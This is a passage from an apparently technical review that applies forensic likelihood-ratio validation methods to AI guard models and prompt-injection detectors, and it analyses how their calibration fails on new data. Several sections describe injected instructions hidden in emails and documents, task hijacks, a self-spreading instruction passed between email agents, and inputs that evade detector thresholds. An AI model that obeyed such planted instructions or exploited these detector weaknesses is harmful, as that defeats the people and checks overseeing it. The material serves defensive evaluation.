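*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) sets out how to decide whether a system is good enough for its output to be used in court. Its recommendations are not binding and cover only systems that report numerical LRs. The organisers invited 21 people, twelve of whom attended a two-day meeting in September 2019. The group included people who had validated systems, people who had presented the results to courts, and people with legal expertise. After five rounds of written comments, the statement was published with 13 authors, two of them anonymous,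 and seven named supporters.

The group applies the rule about population and conditions to both the calibration data and the validation data used to test the finished system. The speakers in the validation data must not appear in any of the training data.

The practitioner decides whether the calibration data are similar enough to the case, since no formula determines this. The practitioner tells the court that the decision is subjective and describes the data so that another expert can challenge the decision. If the decision relied on measurements of mismatch, such as differences in background noise or in the length of the speech, the practitioner should report those too. A practitioner who can't find or collect similar enough data should not compare the recordings.

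If the data are suitable, the system needs a Cllr below 1. Morrison and colleagues call this the only logically justified threshold, because any system below it provides useful information. A well-calibrated system with a Cllr of 0.9 mostly gives weak evidence, but several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, so they see no reason to exclude such a system.

A Cllr below 1 does not guarantee good calibration, so the practitioner also draws a Tippett plot. One curve shows the share of same-speaker pairs with an LR up to each value, and the other shows the share of different-speaker pairs with an LR of at least that value. If all the LRs are too high, both curves shift to the right, and the practitioner should not use the system. The plot also shows the range of LRs the system produced in testing. If that range runs from 1/1,000 to 100 and the case yields an LR of 10,000, the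 practitioner should suspect a mistake, such as calibration data from the wrong population or recording conditions.

### Cllr values from different datasets

The consensus sets a minimum standard but does not define a good Cllr. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) looked for an answer in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, which reviews 136 publications on automated and semi-automated LR systems. Eighty reported a Cllr, including 93% of those on speaker recognition and none of those on DNA. The reviewers selected 95 values from tests that resembled casework and found no clear pattern. In speaker recognition alone, the values in their table range from 0.009 to 0.98. The reviewers warn that the values may depend more on the dataset than on the method.

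Their face-comparison results illustrate this. Two studies used the same proficiency tests from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, and one also used three later tests.

| Year of test | Cllr in one study | Cllr in the other study |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 2012 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| 2013 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 2017 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2018 | not tested | 0.73 |
| 2019 | not tested | 1.14 |
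| 2020 | not tested | 1.66 |

In both studies, the method did worse than a constant LR of 1 on the 2012 test. A reader would think the method excellent after seeing only the 0.12 from 2011, but would reject it after seeing only the 1.66 from 2020. Some of this variation may be due to chance if the tests contained few comparisons.

Voice researchers have a shared dataset, forensic_eval_01, which reflects the conditions of a real case. Eight studies in the review used it. Their Cllr values still range from 0.208 to 0.674, but because the dataset is the same, the range better reflects differences between the systems. One system had a Cllr of 0.593, two-thirds of which was calibration loss, so better calibration could have lowered it greatly. The system with a Cllr of 0.674 had almost no calibration loss, but its scores did not separate the speakers well.

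The glass studies in the review give a rough idea of the effect of using data from elsewhere. Two studies took their background data from a German police database and tested on glass from a university in Florida. Their Cllr values were 0.067 and 0.29, with calibration loss making up about three-quarters of each. A study that used only glass from Dutch casework had a Cllr of 0.008, less than half of it calibration loss. The studies also differed in their methods and in the glass, so the mismatch may explain only part of the difference in Cllr.

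Van Lierop and colleagues recommend that researchers test their systems on shared public benchmarks. This would let researchers compare systems, but only under the benchmarks' conditions. Under the consensus rules, practitioners would still need to test their system on data that resemble the case.

### When matching data are scarce

*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* describes the compromises analysts make when suitable calibration texts are scarce. An analyst deciding whether a suspect wrote a threatening letter may find few comparable threats by known authors, and requiring the right dialect as well may leave too few to fit the regression. The field has no clear standard for how similar the texts must be, or in which respects, so the analyst has to choose, run extra tests to support the choice, and defend it against opposing experts.

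The analyst also has to decide how to build the different-author pairs. They can pair other people's texts with the disputed text or with the suspect's known writing, or they can use only authors unconnected with the case. These options can give systematically different LRs, and there is little research on which is best for authorship.

The paper proposes doing without a calibration set. It starts from LambdaG, a method that compares the disputed text with both the suspect's writing and a set of reference texts. The resulting score already has the form of a log LR, but it can overstate the evidence when texts are long or repetitive. The better of two proposed fixes, the Hapax Correction, adjusts the score according to how much unique material the text contains for its size. In tests on 15 collections, ranging from academic papers to tweets, it had a lower Cllr than logistic regression 45%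 of the time. In 57% of the tests where it did worse, its Cllr was within 5% of logistic regression's, so it was more than 5% worse in a little under a quarter of all tests.

That is a good result for an analyst who has no matching data. It is less promising for safety classifiers, because a guard model's logit gap is not built by comparing two populations, and there is no obvious reason why a fixed correction would turn it into an LR. The method also needs reference texts, and showing that it works in a particular kind of case still requires labelled test data from that kind of case.

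### The dispute over reporting a single likelihood ratio

All these choices affect the LR, but a court may hear only the final number. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that Bayes' rule does not justify this practice, because it applies to people updating their beliefs with their own LR, not an expert's.

Their argument starts from the denominator of the LR, the probability of the evidence if the suspect is not the source. This is an average over everyone else who could be:

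p(evidence | another source) = w1 p1 + w2 p2 + … + wN pN

Here pj is the probability of the evidence if person j is the source, and wj is the probability that person j is the source, given that the suspect is not. Two jurors who agree on every pj can still reach different LRs if they disagree about who else might be the source. For the same reason, the LR of a safety classifier's flag depends on the mix of benign prompts.

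More data reduce the disagreement about the probabilities but don't remove it. In an example about broken windows, Lund and Iyer use measurements from 2,269 glass samples and point out that many different distributions are consistent with them. They want experts to calculate the LR under many sets of assumptions, which they call a lattice of assumptions, and report the resulting ranges, which they call an uncertainty pyramid.

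In *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) agree that jurors must assign their own likelihood ratio (LR). They call the contrary position a straw man, saying that to their knowledge no one has suggested it. In practice, the expert explains the LR, the lawyers question the expert, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies the number. Gittelson and colleagues also deny that the expert's LR could deviate from a true one, because an LR describes someone's state of knowledge. In their view, calibration and validation studies show that the numbers experts report are appropriate. They support sensitivity analysis, but note that varying the model fitted to one dataset often captures only a small fraction of the variation in LRs.

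Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, later calculated how much validation results should matter to a juror. Their imaginary juror, Alice, starts out knowing nothing about a fingerprint examiner's record. When the examiner reports a match, her LR is 4. It rises to 358 after she sees test results in which examiners declared a match for 3,663 of 5,969 pairs from the same finger and for 6 of 4,083 pairs from different fingers. Without any test results, even if an examiner reported an LR of a billion, Alice's LR would be only about 2. These figures depend on her starting assumptions, which Lund and Iyer call placeholders.

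Test results can also show how much evidence an answer provides. In a study of cartridge cases that Lund and Iyer discuss, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 1% of pairs from the same gun and 34% of pairs from different guns. An inconclusive answer therefore has an LR of about 1/33, which is fairly strong evidence that the guns are different, even though the word sounds neutral. A "medium" rating from a moderation service could be just as misleading to a customer who doesn't have the corresponding rates for that service.

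The 2017 objection is right that an LR depends on choices of population, model and data, and that nobody can judge the number without knowing them. It does not show that another way of reporting would be better, because an error rate also depends on a choice of test cases, as Lund and Iyer acknowledge. The reply is right that courts have a procedure for questioning those choices. But it relies on validation studies resembling the case, and Lund and Iyer (2024) treat that resemblance as a personal judgement too. Alice's LR of 358, for example, holds only if she considers the tests representative.

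The reply is also less convincing for safety classifiers, because a customer who receives an LR from a provider usually can't cross-examine anyone about the calibration set. Lund and Iyer suggest that experts publish a table with one row per test, giving the circumstances and the result. A provider could publish a similar table with the score, label, language and topic of each calibration prompt. Customers could then calculate an LR from the rows that resemble their own traffic.

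### From single cases to a stream of inputs

A voice analyst can assemble a calibration set for one pair of recordings, but nobody can collect calibration data for each prompt a safety filter receives, since prompts differ in language, length and subject. The closest forensic practice is what the 2021 consensus calls anticipatory validation. A laboratory tests its system in advance under the conditions it expects to meet, and for each new case the practitioner judges whether the conditions of an existing test are similar enough. A filter's operator would have to automate that judgement for every prompt or accept an LR that averages over a mix of conditions.

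A filter also can't stop when the calibration data are unsuitable, as a forensic examiner can. It has to pass the prompt, block it or send it to someone else. It could assign LR = 1 to unfamiliar prompts, but where harm is rare that would let nearly all of them through. Attackers would then have a reason to write in whatever language or format the calibration set lacks.

Medicine may be a closer parallel to safety classification than the courtroom is, because a clinic applies the same test to many patients. A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the kind of patients tested, which doctors call the spectrum effect. For example, the LR of Elie and Coste's smear test was much higher in routine screening than at a referral clinic. A clinic can allow for this effect by using figures from patients similar to its own. This works because patients, unlike attackers who change their prompts,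 do not change their symptoms to get past the test.

The consensus threshold for Cllr also transfers poorly to safety filters. In the earlier example, where the benign mean on a real service is −1 instead of −3, the old map has a Cllr of 0.68, well below 1. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the operator flags every prompt whose reported chance of harm is at least 50%. Out of a million prompts, the filter catches 211 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raises about 2,500 false alarms. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed harmful prompt, the operator would do better to switch the filter off, which would result in 1,000 errors instead of about 3,300. A Tippett plot of LRs from the service would reveal the bias, but making one requires labelled prompts from the service.

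A filter's operator can identify the relevant population more easily than a forensic voice analyst can, because that population is the filter's own traffic, which the operator can sample at random. In a court case, the relevant population consists of people who might have been speaking, so experts can disagree about who belongs to it.

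## Benchmark tests of guard models and prompt-injection detectors

If a fitted likelihood ratio (LR) applied to all data, a flag from a given classifier would be equally strong evidence on every public dataset. Researchers can check this by running the same released classifier on different datasets. Most report expected calibration error or error rates rather than LRs, but when a study gives both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, dividing the first by the second gives the LR of a flag.

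### One guard model on many datasets

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. Llama-Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset to 68.1% on HarmBench's prompts. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 14.4%, but its ECE on individual datasets ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident, since several of them make most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Low confidence in correct flags also contributed to Llama-Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) of 68.1% on HarmBench. All of HarmBench's prompts are harmful, and Llama-Guard missed 49.8% of them. Those misses can add at most 49.8 points to the ECE, so at least 18 points must come from correct flags with low confidence. The same may be true of WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% on jailbreak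 prompts. If all those prompts count as harmful, its F1 of 92.8% means that it missed about 13% of them, so at least 21 points must come from correct flags with low confidence.

ECE also depends on the share of harmful prompts, which varies widely among these datasets. The next table lists the ECE of three Llama-Guard versions alongside the LR of a flag, calculated from the error rates that Liu and colleagues report.

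| Dataset | Share harmful | Llama-Guard: LR (ECE) | Llama-Guard2: LR (ECE) | Llama-Guard3: LR (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 8.5 (9.0%) | 8.9 (13.7%) | 8.5 (13.9%) |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 34 (11.0%) | 12 (15.9%) | 10 (14.5%) |
| AegisSafetyTest | 65% | 19 (29.6%) | 12 (34.7%) | 24 (33.4%) |
| XSTest | 44% | 5.5 (20.5%) | 12 (12.2%) | 29 (13.9%) |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 16 (28.6%) | 16 (26.8%) | 15 (20.5%) |

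A guard model's expected calibration error (ECE) has little to do with the likelihood ratio (LR) of its flag, so a table of ECEs can't show whether an LR will hold on another dataset. Llama-Guard2's ECE nearly triples from XSTest to AegisSafetyTest, but its flag has an LR of about 12 on both. The original Llama-Guard has about the same ECE on OpenAI's dataset and ToxicChat, but the LR of its flag differs by a factor of four.

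Llama-Guard's lowest LR comes from XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones. The model flags 15.2% of these but only 1.4% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat. The LRs for AegisSafetyTest are rough because it has only 126 safe prompts, and each model flagged between three and six of them.

The calibration of guard models that judge responses also depends on which chatbot wrote the response. On one set of jailbreak attempts, a HarmBench classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.0% on answers from Qwen and 30.1% on answers from Solar. The test included only 62 answers from Qwen and 45 from Solar, so chance accounts for some of that gap.

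### What simple recalibration repaired

Liu and colleagues then tried three corrections that leave the guard model unchanged. One of them, temperature scaling, adjusts the slope. When they chose the temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets, the average ECE on prompts across six models fell from 21.1% to 20.5%. Matching data helped more. With a temperature chosen on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training set, Llama-Guard's ECE on the WildGuardMix test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, whereas the XSTest temperature lowered it to 26.0%. Llama-Guard3's ECE fell from 20.5% to 16.4%. That is still a large error, perhaps because temperature scaling cannot shift scores that are all too high or all too low.

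Contextual calibration shifts a guard model's scores without needing labels. The developer gives the model a blank input, records its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", and divides the corresponding probabilities for every real prompt by these. After rescaling, the odds of harm for each prompt have been multiplied by the blank input's odds of being safe. Llama-Guard assigns the blank input a 75.5% probability of being safe, so its odds of harm triple. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell by between 0.2 and 2.9 points for five of the six models. But WildGuard assigns the blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies its odds of harm by about 200. Its ECE dropped to 0.1% on HarmBench, where everything is harmful, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset. The method would give correct likelihood ratios only if the blank input's score corresponded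 to a likelihood ratio of 1, and there is no particular reason why it should.

Batch calibration estimates a model's bias from its average prediction over all the test inputs, instead of its prediction on a blank input. This works badly when most of the inputs belong to one class, as on HarmBench, where it raised Llama-Guard3's expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.8% to 23.3%.

On jailbreak prompts, the average ECE of the six models was 51%. Temperature scaling lowered it to 49% and contextual calibration to 44%. Liu and colleagues did not test logistic regression, which would have fitted the slope and the shift together.

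### Newer guard models

Later guard models are better calibrated on average, but their calibration errors are still large. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models for semantic robustness and reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35–40%. Afterward, two sizes of Llama Guard 3 still had ECEs between 0.23 and 0.29 on BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot responses.

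A more radical design comes from Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the text itself is under each label, and its score is

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

LLaDA-Guard's score is a log likelihood ratio (LR) by definition. To estimate each term of the ratio, the model hides some of the words and measures how well it can fill them in, first given the label "safe" and then given the label "unsafe". Training used equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so there are no class odds to subtract. LLaDA-Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out benchmarks was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest conventional guard models.

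That result is encouraging, but it does not establish that the LRs are right. The two probabilities are approximations, and any LR the model learned reflects the mix of examples in its two training datasets. ECE is also a poor test of the LRs, because Lek and colleagues turn the score into a probability by assuming equal base rates, while only 13% of ToxicChat's prompts are harmful. Even perfect LRs would therefore have a positive ECE on ToxicChat.

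The same study shows that a model can rank examples well and still have a badly placed threshold. On ToxicChat, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores higher than LLaDA-Guard on area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking (90.5 to 84.5), but lower on F1 at the standard threshold of 0.5 (69.0 to 77.6).

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, found a similar pattern in models trained to predict whether a guard model's decision is correct. They trained these models on twelve safety datasets and tested them on a thirteenth, holding out each of the thirteen in turn. The best average ECE was 0.206, for a model whose AUROC was 0.78. They therefore recommend using the predictions to rank decisions for review, not as estimates of accuracy. Their data also allow rough LR estimates for three current guard models. Averaged over the datasets, Granite Guardian 3.1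 missed 59% of harmful inputs and flagged 10% of benign ones, so a flag from it would have an LR of about 4. Qwen3Guard missed 46% and flagged 7%, for an LR of about 8, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard missed 49% and flagged 6%, for an LR of about 9.

### Prompt-injection detectors with a frozen threshold

Input varies more for prompt-injection detectors, because an attack can be a user's message or an instruction embedded in an email. Biswas tested ProtectAI-v2 and the versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 with 86 million and 22 million parameters. For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of 399 benign prompts in a dataset of direct attacks, then applied it unchanged to other inputs.

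One of these was a set of jailbreak prompts. The others were emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. In some, the instruction inserted a scam or misinformation. In the rest it hijacked the task without harmful wording, for instance by making the model reply in code or another language. Biswas put a fourth detector through the same procedure, a general language model (Qwen2.5-7B) that answers whether the input contains an injection. The table gives the LR of a flag for each detector:

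| Inputs | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks (source of the threshold) | 45 | 47 | 16 | 69 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 66 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 0.9 | 5.4 | 3.7 | about 500 |
| Task hijacks in documents | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | about 200 |

On the source dataset, a flag from the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model is strong evidence of an attack and would raise the probability from a base rate of 0.1% to 4.5%. On hijacked documents, a flag is very weak evidence and would raise it only to 0.2%. ProtectAI-v2 flags 31% of the hijacked documents and 40% of the benign ones, so its flag is slight evidence that a document is benign.

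The figures for direct attacks are based on only about four false alarms per detector, and Biswas set the thresholds on the same benign prompts, which favours the detectors. The very high values for the judge are based on roughly one false alarm among 778 documents. The judge's weakness is that it missed 80% of the hijacks.

A flag from the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an LR one-eighth as large for jailbreaks as for direct attacks, even though the model caught 99% of jailbreaks and only 47% of direct attacks. The LR was lower because the FPR was 17% for jailbreaks, compared with 1% for direct attacks. A study that reported only detection rates would make the jailbreak row look like the better result.

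Biswas tested why the detectors missed the hijacks. ProtectAI-v2 gave a set of harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. The average was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instructions but 0.6 with the same amount of meaningless padding, so length didn't cause the drop. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 reacted mainly to harmful wording, which hijacks don't have to contain.

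Biswas tested the hidden instructions on two small language models, and about four in ten worked. The detectors missed successful and unsuccessful attacks at similar rates, so the LRs would change little if "harmful" meant only attacks that work.

Pooled expected calibration error (ECE) obscured most of the calibration problems. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on scams and misinformation in documents, the pooled ECE was only 0.062, but the ECE on the attacks alone was 0.907. The pooled figure was low because only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks. The 0.907 is also easy to misread. It means that the attacks had an average score of about 0.09, but the detector still caught 78% of them because its threshold was 0.004. A score this low was moderate evidence of an attack, although most readers would take it to mean that the input was almost certainly safe.

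### Lost discrimination and a displaced scale

The likelihood ratio of a flag can fall because the classifier discriminates less well, so that harmful and benign scores overlap more. It can also fall because the scores have shifted relative to a fixed threshold, even though the two classes remain well separated. In the second case, recalibration can correct the shift.

Cllr distinguishes between these. Suppose a developer publishes the LRs from the direct attacks, which for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 are 47 for a flag and 0.54 for no flag. The third column of the table shows the Cllr if a customer uses those two numbers on other inputs. The last column shows the Cllr if the customer instead uses LRs measured on those inputs. The values in the last column are slightly optimistic because the LRs are fitted and tested on the same data.

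| Detector and inputs | AUROC | Cllr with LRs from direct attacks | Cllr with refitted LRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M, direct attacks | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M, jailbreaks | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M, scams in documents | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M, hijacks in documents | 0.63 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| ProtectAI-v2, direct attacks | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
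| ProtectAI-v2, jailbreaks | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| ProtectAI-v2, scams in documents | 0.44 | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| ProtectAI-v2, hijacks in documents | 0.42 | 1.81 | 0.99 |

On jailbreaks, refitting halves the Cllr of the larger Prompt-Guard-2, so most of its problem there was the scale of its scores. On hijacks, refitting only brings the Cllr of both detectors back to about 1, so their flags are no longer misleading but provide almost no information.

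A better threshold doesn't fix these cases either. When Biswas reset the threshold using the benign documents themselves, so that 1% of them were flagged, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 4% of the hijacks and ProtectAI-v2 caught 0.7%. Biswas concludes that no threshold makes these detectors work on hidden instructions. That is slightly overstated, because the larger Prompt-Guard-2 still caught 32% of the scams and misinformation. The new threshold raised its LR on those attacks from 5.4 to 32, although it caught fewer than half as many of them as before.

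Biswas describes the language-model judge as the opposite case, a pure calibration failure. Its AUROC on hijacks is 0.91, so it mostly ranks them above benign documents, but their scores fall below the frozen threshold. The judge has also lost some discrimination. If the scores were Gaussian with equal variances, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 would catch only about a third of the hijacks at an FPR of 1%. (The same calculation gives 3% and 29% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on hijacks and scams, close to the measured 4% and 32%.) Lowering the threshold would help the judge, but at that FPR most hijacks would probably still get through.

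### Testing on datasets left out of training

A developer with data from many sources can estimate before release how much discrimination a classifier will lose on new data by leaving whole datasets out of training. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* for linear probes on four language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Each test requires a newly trained probe, unlike tests of a fixed classifier, but both measure transfer to new data.

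The probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which trains and tests on different prompts from the same datasets. Its AUROC fell to 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. This means that the share of harmful–benign pairs in which the probe scored the benign prompt higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, the drop in AUROC was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

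A likely reason is that most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can often predict a prompt's label by recognising which dataset it came from. A simple classifier identified the dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time. Fomin does not claim to have proved this explanation, because removing the features that looked most like shortcuts hardly changed the results. Seven standard methods for improving transfer changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

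Both faults appear in Fomin's results. On held-out datasets that contain both classes, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, and the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 0.4% of the instructions in a benign dataset called Dolly and 17.4% of the emails in the Enron archive. It caught 90.8% of AdvBench, a set of blatantly harmful requests. A flag thus has an LR of about 230 if the benign traffic resembles Dolly and about 5 if it resembles Enron, with the same attacks. (Each rate comes from a slightly different probe, so these figures are approximate.)

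Fomin also tested released detectors without retraining them. One from the company Deepset caught nearly every attack but flagged 82% of benign inputs, so its flag has an LR of about 1.2. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 37.3% of hidden injections at an FPR of 0.4%, for an LR of 93, whereas Biswas's data gave an LR of 2 to 5. The studies differ in their attacks, operating points and benign inputs. Biswas compared poisoned documents with clean documents of the same kind. Fomin's benign inputs were mostly ordinary instructions and questions, with one archive of emails, and a detector that flags few of those may still flag many clean documents.

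For a language-model judge, even the wording of its instructions matters. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four different instructions for detecting hidden injections:

| Instruction to the judge | TPR | FPR | LR of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to classify | 11.0% | 1.4% | 8 |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 47 |
| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 13 |
| "Security analyst" role | 93.0% | 18.9% | 5 |

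With the last instruction, the judge also flagged 91% of benign emails that came from the same source as some of the attacks. Rewriting the instruction in effect creates a new classifier, so the old likelihood ratios no longer apply.

### A calibrated alarm rate on new tasks

The most direct test of a calibration set is in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026), which examines DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI agents that handle email. A malicious instruction can spread if an agent copies it into a reply that another agent later reads. DonkeyRail uses three text-similarity measures and a logistic regression to flag replies that closely resemble the emails the agent has retrieved.

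In its original benchmark, DonkeyRail flagged every positive example and 29 of 1,500 negative ones, so its flag had an LR of about 52. Xiao then ran chains of three agents in which a planted email asked each agent to add seven to a ticket number and pass the request on. An attack counted as successful if both later agents added seven to new ticket numbers. With replies from GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 attacks succeeded. DonkeyRail flagged 11 of those 19 replies and 70 of 192 legitimate replies, which lowered the LR of a flag to 1.6.

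Part of the fall comes from a different definition of harm. The original benchmark often labeled text as positive based on whether it contained a fixed role-play phrase, which is easier for a similarity score to detect than an instruction that still works after rewording.

Xiao also tried to correct the threshold. For each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule set the threshold so that it would flag at most three of 192 legitimate replies, and it flagged none. On 192 new legitimate replies from each model, with different request templates and email formats, the rule flagged 15 from Luna and 69 from Sol. It caught only one of the 19 successful attacks on Luna, so the LR of a flag was about 0.7, though this figure is imprecise because it rests on a single detection. None of the attacks on Sol succeeded, so its LR can't be calculated.

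The 192 replies, which raised no alarms, came from only 24 templates. If replies to the same template tend to behave alike, the effective sample is closer to 24, and the result rules out only false-positive rates above about 12% with 95% confidence, compared with about 1.6% if all 192 replies were independent. Luna's 8% rate on the new tasks is within the 12% limit, but Sol's 36% is well above it, so the change of tasks must have mattered at least for Sol.

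Recalibrating on the new tasks would not have helped much, because the scores had also stopped reliably separating successful attacks from legitimate replies. The AUROC for this distinction was 0.64 in this experiment and 0.41 in an earlier one with the same attacks. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged all 123 replies that correctly quoted an email or reused a template at the user's request, because a similarity score does not measure whether the user permitted the copying.

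Xiao also found a mistake in DonkeyRail's published code, which estimated error rates at a threshold by interpolating between points on a curve instead of counting alarms. For one version of the classifier, the code reported an FPR of 50%, but direct counting gives 1.5%. That version's TPR is 99.7%, so the mistake lowers the LR of a flag from 65 to 2. Mistakes like this carry over into any LRs calculated from published tables.

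### The mix of inputs

None of these studies evaluates its classifier with Cllr, or fits LRs and tests them on another dataset. LLaDA-Guard comes closest because its score is meant to be a log LR, but Lek and colleagues evaluate it with ECE and two other measures that depend on the base rate. The LRs calculated here from published error rates are for flags, not individual scores, so they combine weak and strong scores.

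The larger limitation is that a benchmark's creators decide what it contains, and fitting LRs for every score would not change that. Half of Xiao's legitimate tasks asked for quotation or reuse, and DonkeyRail flagged 71% of Luna's replies to those tasks but only 2% of the others. If such requests made up 5% of legitimate email instead of half, the FPR would be about 5.5% and the LR of a flag would be about 10 instead of 1.6. Xiao says that the reported rates describe this constructed mix and do not estimate how common such tasks are in real email. Fomin notes that leaving datasets out can make a classifier look better or worse than it would be in production, depending on how well the datasets represent real traffic.

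## Measurements on real user prompts and after model updates

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim and colleagues test thresholds set on curated prompts against two logs of real users' prompts. ToxicChat contains queries to a chatbot demo, and WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

### Thresholds from curated prompts, tested on chat logs

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal computation. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden states for signs of refusal, and the fourth is a linear probe. As a baseline, they added a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text such as the gibberish in some attacks. They ran all five on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, open chat models with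 7 or 8 billion parameters.

For each of the 20 combinations, they set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a dataset of curated instructions, then applied it to 500 benign prompts from each log. On ToxicChat, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations flagged more than the 5% target. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged few prompts of any kind and caught only 3.7% of attacks.

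A threshold set from 200 prompts is noisy because it sits near the tenth-highest score. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that this noise could plausibly raise the false-positive rate (FPR) to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates on ToxicChat are higher than that. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, the FPR stayed below the rate from the Dolly threshold. The small sample therefore doesn't explain the gap. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed little, so obvious attacks in that data don't explain it either.

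The cause is that Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, which puts the threshold too low. MTK and the linear probe also used other Dolly prompts as benign reference examples, which is another reason their scores for Dolly prompts would be low. But GradSafe and the perplexity filter used no such examples, and they also exceeded the target on ToxicChat with all four language models.

The likelihood ratio (LR) of a flag is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate (FPR). On Llama-2, the linear probe with the Dolly threshold detects 95.4% of attacks, averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks. At the intended FPR of 5%, a flag would have an LR of 0.954 / 0.05, or about 19. The FPR on ToxicChat was 19.8%, so the LR there is about 5.

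| Linear probe on | Attacks caught | LR at the 5% target | LR on ToxicChat | LR on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 95.4% | 19 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3 | 88.0% | 18 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Mistral | 76.5% | 15 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 15 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The attacks are the same in every column, so the whole difference comes from the benign prompts.

The WildChat column is less certain because software, not people, labelled those prompts as benign. If 5% of them were attacks, the probe on Llama-2 would have a true FPR of about 19% instead of 23%, and the LR would be 4.9 instead of 4.1. Labelling errors of that size would not close the gap.

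### The cost of a threshold that fits real prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested on 500 others. The linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 4.0% of benign prompts but caught only 70.5% of attacks. The LR of a flag recovered to about 18. The LR of no flag rose from 0.06 to 0.31, so the absence of a flag became much weaker evidence that a prompt is harmless.

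On a service that receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them attacks, the old threshold would produce about 198,000 false alarms and miss 46 attacks. The new threshold would produce about 40,000 false alarms and miss 295 attacks. On Vicuna, the same correction cut the detection rate from 76.5% to 40.3%.

An operator could also keep the old threshold and correct only the LRs. For the Llama-2 probe on ToxicChat, the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) at the old threshold is 0.59 with the LRs expected from Dolly and 0.51 with the correct ones. At the new threshold, it is 0.61 with correct LRs. So moving the threshold doesn't make the yes-or-no output more informative on average. It makes a flag stronger evidence and a pass weaker evidence, which may still be worthwhile when every flag takes up a reviewer's time. An LR for each score would avoid this choice, but the paper doesn't fit any.

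A 5% FPR is far too high for most services. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 1%, the best of the four internal detectors, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught only 41.6% of attacks on average, although the detectors' AUROCs, averaged over the attack families, reached 0.962. At an FPR of exactly 1%, a flag from this probe would have an LR of about 42, but the absence of a flag would have an LR of 0.59, which is very weak evidence that a prompt is benign.

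### Attacks that score just below the threshold

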